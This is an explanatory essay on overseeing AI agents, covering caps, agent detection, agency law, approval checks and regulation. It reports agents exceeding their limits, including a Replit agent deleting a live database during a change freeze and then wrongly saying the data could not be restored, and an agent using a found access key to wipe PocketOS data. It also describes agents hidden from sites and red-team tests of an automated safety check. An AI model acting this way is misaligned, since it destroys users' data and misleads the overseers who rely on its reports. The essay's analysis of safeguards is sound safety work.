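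The operator of the agent that wrote the blog post later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said that they hadn't told the agent to write the post and hadn't read it beforehand. The operator was free to criticize a maintainer in public. It is much less clear whether they had delegated that permission to the agent, since they had let it run a blog with very little supervision. The distinction hardly mattered to Shambaugh, because the post was public and at first there was nobody to ask to take it down.

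### How Wikipedia treats agents

Wikipedia gives editing permission to people, and normally expects each account to belong to one person. An editor's permission covers an assisted editing tool only because the editor still makes the decisions. An agent that edits by itself counts as a bot and needs its own approval.

An agent may struggle to get that approval, because the operator has to describe the task in advance. Reviewers can test a task like "fix links to pages that have moved", but if the task is "improve articles about forecasting", they can learn little from a trial of 50 edits about what the agent will do next. The March 2026 guideline against adding machine-generated text to articles would still apply to an approved agent. Editors may also strike or hide obviously machine-written comments on discussion pages.

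The guideline exists because a model can write a plausible paragraph in seconds, while an editor may need an hour to check whether the sources support it. Editors also want to discuss a disputed change with someone who can learn from the discussion and be held to a promise. An agent that starts each session with no memory of the last one may agree to stop and then repeat the change the next day.

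The main objection is that these rules also exclude careful agents. An agent that checked whether each citation supported its sentence could do valuable work that few volunteers enjoy. Wikipedia could allow this without accepting that agents inherit their users' permissions, by letting an approved agent post a list of doubtful citations for people to act on. Reviewing the list would still take editors' time, so it would have to be accurate enough to be worth reading.

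### How a site can tell an agent from a person

All these rules depend on recognizing agents, and CAPTCHAs, the old way of doing so, are failing. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, such as picking out the photos that contain traffic lights, that was once easy for people and hard for software. In 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich built a program that solved every one of Google's image puzzles it attempted. An agent running on its user's computer can also ask the user to solve the puzzle. CAPTCHAs also shut out some blind people and annoy most other users.

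Sites can also look for unusual behaviour, such as very regular timing. Amazon identified Comet despite the borrowed string. But a small error rate matters when most visitors are human. If 20,000 of a million visits come from hidden agents, a detector that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of people will stop 18,000 agents and 9,800 people, so more than a third of the visitors it stops will be human.

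The other methods require the agent or its user to provide some proof.

| Method | What it can show | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed requests | Which operator sent the agent | Sites may trust only large, well-known operators. |
| Agent identifier | Which particular agent is acting | Sites can follow one user's agent from place to place. |
| Record of delegated authority | What the user has allowed | The record may reveal the user's plans. |
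| Proof of personhood | That a real person holds the credential | People without documents or suitable devices may lose access. |

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for signing requests. An agent's operator creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. The agent signs each request with the private key, and the site checks the signature with the public one. A valid signature requires the private key, so it is harder to fake than a user-agent string, which anyone can copy. Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, reported in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests this way in tests. Cloudflare also found that ChatGPT's crawler stopped when a site told it to. It accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers, which Perplexity disputed.

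A signature shows who sent an agent, not whether the agent is safe. Signatures work best for agents that run on their operator's servers. If an agent runs on a user's own computer, somebody could extract a key stored there and use it to sign requests from other software. The operator could sign each request remotely instead, but it would then learn which sites the user visits, unless it already sees that.

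An identifier for each agent could let a site block one faulty agent without blocking everyone who uses the same product. But if every site sees the same identifier, sites can combine their records to build up a picture of the user. Giving the agent a different identifier on each site would avoid most of this, but then a site couldn't find out about trouble the agent had caused elsewhere.

A record of delegated authority is a signed statement that a user has allowed a certain agent to do certain things until a certain date. The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in 2026, would require something similar for consumer agents. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, the bill would require users' authorization to be documented, limited in scope and revocable, and would require agents to keep records of their actions. A site should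 see as little of a user's record of delegated authority as possible. If a hotel can see that the agent may spend up to $400 a night, it has less reason to offer a room for $250. The hotel needs to know only that the agent may make this booking.

Proof of personhood verifies people rather than agents. In 2024, Steven Adler and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials". A government or another trusted body would issue one credential to each person, who could use cryptography to prove that they hold one without revealing their name. This would stop someone from opening thousands of accounts, which would make rate limits harder to evade. A credential wouldn't show whether a person or an agent is using an account, because people could give their credentials to their agents. Choosing who issues the credentials is also a problem. The company World scans people's irises to check that each person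 signs up only once, and in 2024 data protection authorities in Spain and Portugal ordered it to stop collecting the scans.

Nobody knows what share of agents identify themselves, since hidden ones are hard to count, but three sources suggest that many don't. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 prominent agents published in February 2026, found that most had no documented practice of disclosing that they were AI. The survey counted products, though, and a few popular ones could account for most of the traffic. Wikimedia's figure of about 33 percent of API requests from unidentified sources includes ordinary scripts and people's tools. The finding that 14 percent of suspected AI code submissions disclosed AI use comes from a group of submissions that maintainers had already flagged as poor.

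### Why a ban on declared agents rewards concealment

When Amazon asked Perplexity to identify its agent, it was asking for the information it needed to block it. Perplexity had little to gain by agreeing. Take an agent whose operator earns V for each task it completes. A site lets declared agents complete a share a of their tasks. It detects hidden agents with probability d, and being caught costs the operator F. Hiding pays if

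**(1 − d) × V − d × F > a × V**

If a task is worth $5, the site catches 20 percent of hidden agents and getting caught costs the operator $10, hiding an agent earns an average of $4 − $2 = $2 a task. If the site bans all agents, declaring the agent earns nothing, so the operator hides it. If the site lets declared agents complete 60 percent of their tasks, declaring earns $3 and becomes the better choice. The site could instead keep its ban and improve detection, but it would need to catch at least a third of hidden agents and would probably stop more people by mistake.

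Like a ban on crawlers by name, a ban on agents removes only those that identify themselves. The remaining agents are the ones whose operators were willing to hide them, and the site's owners know less about them.

The calculation leaves out conscience and reputation. Perhaps because of these, some operators declare their agents even when they lose traffic by doing so. A large company has more to lose than an anonymous one if it is caught running undeclared agents. But concern for reputation doesn't guarantee that a company will declare all its agents. OpenAI's consumer agent was signing its requests before the Wikimedia Foundation traced undeclared editing agents to the same company.

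Allowing declared agents to do more doesn't suit every site, because some have good reasons to exclude agents altogether. A dating site or a support group for bereaved parents may exist so that people can talk to other people. Such a site can't offer agents a worthwhile share of the activity, so it has to rely on detection, proof of personhood or penalties.

### What a user can delegate, and who answers for the agent

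Agency law is the long-standing set of legal rules for people who act on behalf of others, and *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies it to AI. Under the standard American definition, a principal and an agent both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Software can't legally consent, so an AI agent doesn't quite fit this definition, but it raises many of the same problems.

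The most useful idea is authority, which can be implied as well as stated. An office assistant told to stock the kitchen may buy coffee without asking, but probably not a $9,000 espresso machine. In Kolt's example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The user doesn't say which platforms the agent may use, when it should check with the user or whether it can pass work to other agents. A sensible employee would infer some limits from custom and fear of dismissal. Kolt warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling agents, may not work well on software that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret.

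Authority from a principal also doesn't oblige anyone else to deal with the agent. A landlord can insist on meeting a tenant in person, however clearly the tenant has instructed a representative. Agency law differs here from the inheritance argument, in which the user's consent also settles the matter for the site. Agency law does cover agents who hide who their principal is, but Amazon's complaint is about the reverse situation, in which it knew who the customer was but not that an agent was acting.

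Some acts, such as taking a driving test or testifying in court, can't be delegated to anyone. In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg (2026) propose that EU countries list legal acts that nobody may delegate to AI. For other acts, they suggest a "traffic light" system in which the authorization a task needs depends on its risk. Comparing prices might be green, an ordinary purchase amber and taking out a mortgage red. The idea is sensible, but many steps that are harmless individually can be risky together. An agent could commit its user to a holiday by booking a flight, a hotel and a non-refundable tour, even though none of those bookings would be rated red.

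If an agent orders 40 kettles when its user asked for four, the seller sees a normal order from a genuine account. Making the seller bear the cost of a mistake it couldn't have noticed would be hard on it. Making the user pay is simple and gives people a reason to choose their agents carefully, but the user didn't write the software and probably can't test it. It is probably fairest to hold the user responsible for what they asked for, and the developer responsible when the agent does something else. A record of the user's instructions would often be enough to show which of them is responsible.

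The developer may not be neutral, either. The Regulatory Review reports that the law professor Christina Lee calls developers "shadow principals" because they keep influencing an agent after the user adopts it. A developer could set a shopping agent to favour retailers that share revenue with it. If that added $3 to each of ten million purchases, users would lose $30 million, and few would notice. Such an agent uses its user's permissions partly for somebody else's benefit, which the inheritance argument doesn't account for.

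Lee would adapt human agents' duties of loyalty to cover developers. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, also cited by The Regulatory Review, rely more on engineering and want agents to explain their plans before acting, so that users can catch mistakes. A user could spot an order for 40 kettles in such a plan, but a hidden preference for certain retailers would be much harder to see because the plan would show only the kettle the agent had chosen.

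## Setting limits for AI agents and relaxing them

A company that lets an AI agent buy office supplies needs three figures to decide how fast the agent may buy. Suppose the company can tolerate losing $2,000 to a fault, each wrong purchase costs it $50, and staff take 20 minutes to notice a fault and stop the agent. The company can afford 40 wrong purchases in those 20 minutes, so the cap is two a minute. This is the earlier loss formula, rearranged:

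**cap per minute = tolerable loss ÷ (loss per action × minutes to notice and stop)**

The calculation assumes that every purchase during the fault is wrong. That is too pessimistic for an agent that occasionally picks the wrong size, but about right for one that has misread its instructions and keeps acting on them.

The 20-minute figure is probably the least reliable. If a fault starts at 6 p.m. and nobody looks until 8 a.m., an agent buying two items a minute makes 1,680 wrong purchases and loses $84,000. The company could lower the cap at night to one purchase every 21 minutes. It could also use a cumulative cap that halts the agent after every 40 purchases until someone has looked at them.

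Bursts count towards the total. If a token bucket enforces the cap and lets the agent make ten purchases at once, the steady rate must fall to 1.5 a minute, because 10 + 20 × 1.5 = 40.

### One cap for many agents

If 100 agents run on the same model and may make correlated errors, the cap of two purchases a minute should apply to the whole group. Dividing it equally would give each agent 1.2 purchases an hour, so an agent that needs five items for a meeting would take more than three hours to buy them. A shared pool works better because any agent can draw on it while the group stays within two purchases a minute. But one faulty agent could use up the pool and hold up the other 99, so each agent also needs its own cap.

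Whether a group of agents needs a combined cap depends on who bears the loss. If 100 households each own an agent and can each afford to lose $2,000, a limit of two purchases a minute per agent may suit them all. But a faulty update to all the agents could still cost the households $200,000 in total and leave shops with 4,000 wrong orders in 20 minutes. No single household has much reason to prevent that, but the company that runs the model does, and it is usually the only party that can see all the agents at once.

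A cap on each account fails when one user can run many agents. A user with 50 accounts, each allowed two purchases a minute, can make 100 purchases a minute. At $50 a purchase, a fault would cost $100,000 in 20 minutes. Running several accounts is easy and may be innocent. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used several accounts in 2019 when it tested AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, against people online. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the extra accounts let them run games in parallel and helped AlphaStar avoid identification.

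A cap therefore has to apply to something that users can't easily multiply, such as a payment card or a verified person. A shop can also cap the use of whatever it wants to protect, for example by limiting how many units of a product all agents together may order in an hour. It then needs to know which orders come from agents, but not whose agents they are.

### Bursts and averages in StarCraft

StarCraft players command armies in real time, and a player who can direct dozens of units one by one may beat a larger force. DeepMind limited how fast its agent AlphaStar could act because StarCraft's designers had built the game around human speed. In December 2018, AlphaStar beat the professional player MaNa in five straight games.

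Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, found that AlphaStar averaged 180 actions a minute in the second game, while MaNa averaged 270. Capping AlphaStar's average at MaNa's level therefore wouldn't have restrained it. AlphaStar was also slower in its fastest five seconds, with a rate of 495 actions a minute compared with MaNa's 615.

MaNa reached his peak rate of actions early in the game by flicking between groups of units without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in combat. Korzekwa counted six occasions when AlphaStar averaged more than 500 precise actions a minute for over five seconds, and found no human who clearly exceeded about 450 in a battle. He concluded that AlphaStar's speed had probably decided the match, though he thought this was harder to prove than many critics did.

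DeepMind had also limited bursts, to 600 actions a minute over five seconds and 300 over a full minute. It took these limits from human play, which includes many clicks that do nothing, so they were too high for a program that wasted few actions in battle.

DeepMind limited the 2019 version of AlphaStar to 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that limits over longer periods also applied, to keep the average reasonable. AlphaStar still ranked above 99.8 percent of the human players it could be compared with. In smaller experiments, Vinyals and colleagues found that it played much worse under tighter limits and no better under looser ones. They suggest that with more actions available, it spent its training on fine control of units and learned fewer strategies.

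The shopping agent needs both kinds of limit for the same reason. A cap of 2,880 purchases a day allows the same average rate as two a minute, but it would let the agent make them all at once, which would cost $144,000 if they were wrong. A cap on bursts alone would let a fault that causes wrong purchases at a slow rate continue for weeks. The company should also count only actions that can do harm toward these limits. If page views count too, the agent may use up its allowance comparing prices, and the company will be tempted to raise a limit that was protecting it.

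### What to limit besides speed

| What to limit | Example | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | The agent makes at most two purchases a minute. | A single disastrous action |
| Spending | It spends at most $200 an order and $2,000 a day. | Harm that costs nothing at the time, such as deleting a file |
| Reach | It can open the files of one project only. | Serious damage inside that project |
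| Irreversible actions | Its deletions take effect after 48 hours. | A mistake that nobody notices within 48 hours |
| Access to live systems | It works on a copy of the database, and a person transfers the changes. | A bad change that the person approves |

Caps on speed and spending prevent most of the harm a shopping agent could do, but they offer very little protection against an agent that writes and runs code, because one command can delete a company's data. The limits in the last three rows matter much more for coding agents, as several companies learned after giving an agent the same access as a human engineer.

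### Agents with an engineer's access

In July 2025, an AI coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database during an experiment by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that a freeze on all changes was in force. The agent then wrote that Lemkin couldn't restore the data, but he did. Lemkin asked how anyone could use a tool that "ignores all orders and deletes your database".

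Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, agreed that the deletion was unacceptable and, according to NDTV, promised a refund and an investigation. The company began separating development databases from live ones automatically, improved its tools for restoring data and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Its documentation now describes agent sessions as connected to the development database.

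When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked. This is weak evidence of why it made the deletion, since a language model can produce a plausible confession whatever the cause. The agent was able to make the deletion because the freeze was only an instruction and did not remove its access.

The second case is disputed. In December 2025, a service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, went down after engineers used Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro make changes, that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior employee called this and another outage "small but entirely foreseeable".

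Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The disruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon said Kiro asks for authorization by default, but the employee had "broader permissions than expected", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon also denied that a second incident had affected AWS.

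The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests, since Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro was involved and the Financial Times' sources don't dispute that it had too much access. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the tools reportedly had the same permissions as an operator and didn't need a second person's approval. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

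A third deletion, in April 2026, took nine seconds. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 wiped the live data of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, and caused a 30-hour outage. The hosting company, Railway, gives its version of events in Abdelwahab's post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was working on something unrelated when it found an access key on the user's computer and used it to send a delete command through Railway's API. The key covered the user's whole account, although Railway also offers keys that cover a single project.

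A person who deleted the same data from Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the API deleted it immediately. Railway had in effect given programs the looser rule, because it had built the API for scripts whose authors had decided every step beforehand. It recovered the data and now delays deletions by 48 hours in both the dashboard and the API. Railway has to store the data for two extra days, but a mistaken deletion does little harm if someone notices it in time.

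### Whether a person could have done the same

A person with the same access could have caused all three deletions, so Amazon is right about what was possible. But an engineer who knows about a freeze will rarely delete a live database, and one who finds a colleague's key will usually leave it alone. Abdelwahab argues that a person who runs a command knows why, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. He adds that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake, where a person would stop and ask for help. Railway has an interest in this explanation because its own API had no undo, but the explanation fits what happened at PocketOS.

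Most of the fixes, such as peer review, delayed deletion and a separate copy of the database, would also guard against a tired engineer's mistakes. In March 2026 Amazon denied reports that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It said that only one of several recent failures on its shopping site had involved AI, and that in this case an engineer had followed bad advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal page. Limits on what an agent may do would not have prevented that failure, because a person carried out the action.

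Limiting credentials is the one fix that agents need more than people do. Companies often give engineers broad access and rely on their judgment to use little of it. An agent may use any access it finds, so it should have only what its task requires. It should also run where it can't find anyone else's credentials.

### Asking the user to approve each step

Many agents ask their users before they take a risky step. Suppose a proper check takes two minutes, because the user has to read a command and work out what it would change. A user who did nothing else could check 30 requests an hour. An agent that asks 200 times an hour leaves the user 18 seconds for each request. If the user is willing to spend ten minutes an hour on checks, they can check five requests, so the agent would have to take the other 195 steps without asking.

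Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97 percent of its requests to run a command or take a similar step. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment in which it paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

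An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers refused only six that the automated check would have allowed, so using both would have blocked just under 90 percent.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers also risked little, because they weren't working on their own projects. But even if developers were four times as careful with their own code, they would catch only about 54 percent. Anthropic's data from real use supports the same conclusion, though it is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

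Users also turn off permission requests. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

People seem to pay more attention when the agent asks less often and about something larger. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented for approval. Some of those rejections were surely about taste, but they show that people were reading the plans. A sensible design would have the agent ask the user to approve the plan, leave routine steps to an automated check, and ask again before the few irreversible steps. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

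### What regulators require or advise

Binding rules already cover agents at financial firms. The EU's controls on algorithmic trading and the SEC's pre-trade controls apply to trading agents as they do to other trading programs.

Guidance written specifically for agents is mostly voluntary. In its 2026 oversight report, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American broker-dealers, warned that an agent may act without human approval or beyond the authority its user meant to give, and that its steps can be hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider monitoring what agents can access, deciding where a person should be involved, logging agents' actions and restricting what they can do. The report creates no new duties, but FINRA's existing supervision rules still apply.

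Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework for AI agents in January 2026. It advises organizations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before deploying it, and to decide when a person must approve its actions. It also warns that people come to trust a system too much once it has performed reliably, which fits the decline Anthropic measured over a single session.

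The EU's AI Act is binding, but legislators drafted it before agents were in wide use. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones, and most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. Those duties probably would not apply to an ordinary shopping or coding agent. For agents that do count as high-risk, the EU has postponed the duties, in some cases until August 2028.

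In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, a shorter article on the same research, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) criticize the Act's requirements for high-risk agents. The Act requires a stop button, but an agent may have no safe state to return to. For example, someone might halt an agent after it has cancelled an old insurance policy but before it has bought a new one. The Act also requires accuracy, which is hard to define for a task with no single correct result. Gardhouse and Oueslati want technical standards that explain how people can oversee agents in practice, with more emphasis on logging and detecting unusual behavior.

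These are reasonable criticisms, but a stop button is still worth having for the many agents that can halt safely between purchases. The Act and the two sets of guidance don't specify how many actions an agent may take or how much it may spend, so companies have to work out these limits themselves. Regulators have no common standard for judging them.

### Widening a limit in stages

A company that starts with tight limits needs to know when it can loosen them. Anthropic introduced Claude Code's automated check in stages, first offering it as a research preview on one subscription plan (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). The company then tested the check against manual approval for several months, and in August 2026 made it the default for most individual and team subscribers, while leaving it optional for large organizations. The limits can also tighten again. If the check blocks three actions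 in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the user has to go back to approving steps by hand.

That trigger returns control to the people who caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. They may do better here, because a request that follows several blocks is unusual. Pausing the agent until someone has read the log would be safer but would interrupt more work.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the check with synthetic dangerous actions. The share the check missed fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. This result is more convincing because it came partly from attacks Anthropic had never seen, though Anthropic itself still decided what counted as good enough.

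The office-supplies company could begin with a trial in which the agent proposes purchases and an employee places the orders. Suppose its staff order the wrong thing once in 200 purchases. By the same calculation as for deaths in driverless cars, the company would need 3 ÷ 0.005 = 600 correct proposals in a row to be 95 percent confident that the agent does no worse. If the agent made one mistake, the company would need about 950 proposals in total, and if it made two, about 1,260. The company has to count its employees' mistakes as strictly as the agent's, or it will underestimate their error rate and hold the agent to a higher standard.

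A low error rate justifies letting the agent buy without approval, but not letting it buy faster. The speed cap is set on the assumption that a fault has already begun and every purchase is wrong, so each change needs its own record.

| Change | Record that would justify it |
| --- | --- |
| The agent buys without an employee's approval, at two purchases a minute. | 600 correct proposals in a row, or about 950 with one mistake |
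| The cap rises to eight purchases a minute. | Unannounced drills in which staff notice a planted fault and stop the agent within five minutes every time |
| The cap rises to four purchases a minute. | Refund records showing that a wrong purchase costs $25, not $50 |
| Each of several agents gets its own full cap. | Tests showing that the agents rarely make the same mistake on the same task |

The company should choose beforehand how many mistakes will trigger tighter limits. For example, it could require approval again whenever the agent makes four or more mistakes in 200 purchases. An agent that still errs once in 200 purchases on average would reach that threshold by chance in about 2 percent of 200-purchase batches. If its error rate rose to 4 percent, it would reach the threshold in about 96 percent of batches.

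An agent should also go back to an earlier stage when it gets a new model or moves to a new setting. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop. The shop lost money at first, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. With better models and a second agent supervising, it did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at The Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. Its good record at Anthropic was evidently a poor guide to how it would cope with journalists.

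Going back to the trial stage for every new model need not take long, even when companies release them every few weeks. The office-supplies company can save its first 600 tasks and run each new model through them in an afternoon. This would catch a model that has become worse at choosing toner, though it wouldn't show how the model responds to tricks sellers have invented since the tasks were saved.

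Trials also can't measure rare disasters. Suppose one purchase in 10,000 commits the company to a $50,000 contract by mistake. That adds an average of $5 to the cost of every purchase, 20 times as much as the ordinary errors, which cost 25 cents. Yet a trial of 600 purchases has a 94 percent chance of including no such mistake. The company can raise the speed cap as its record improves, but it should keep the limit on the size of an order and the delay on deletions, because 600 good purchases give little evidence about whether either is still needed.
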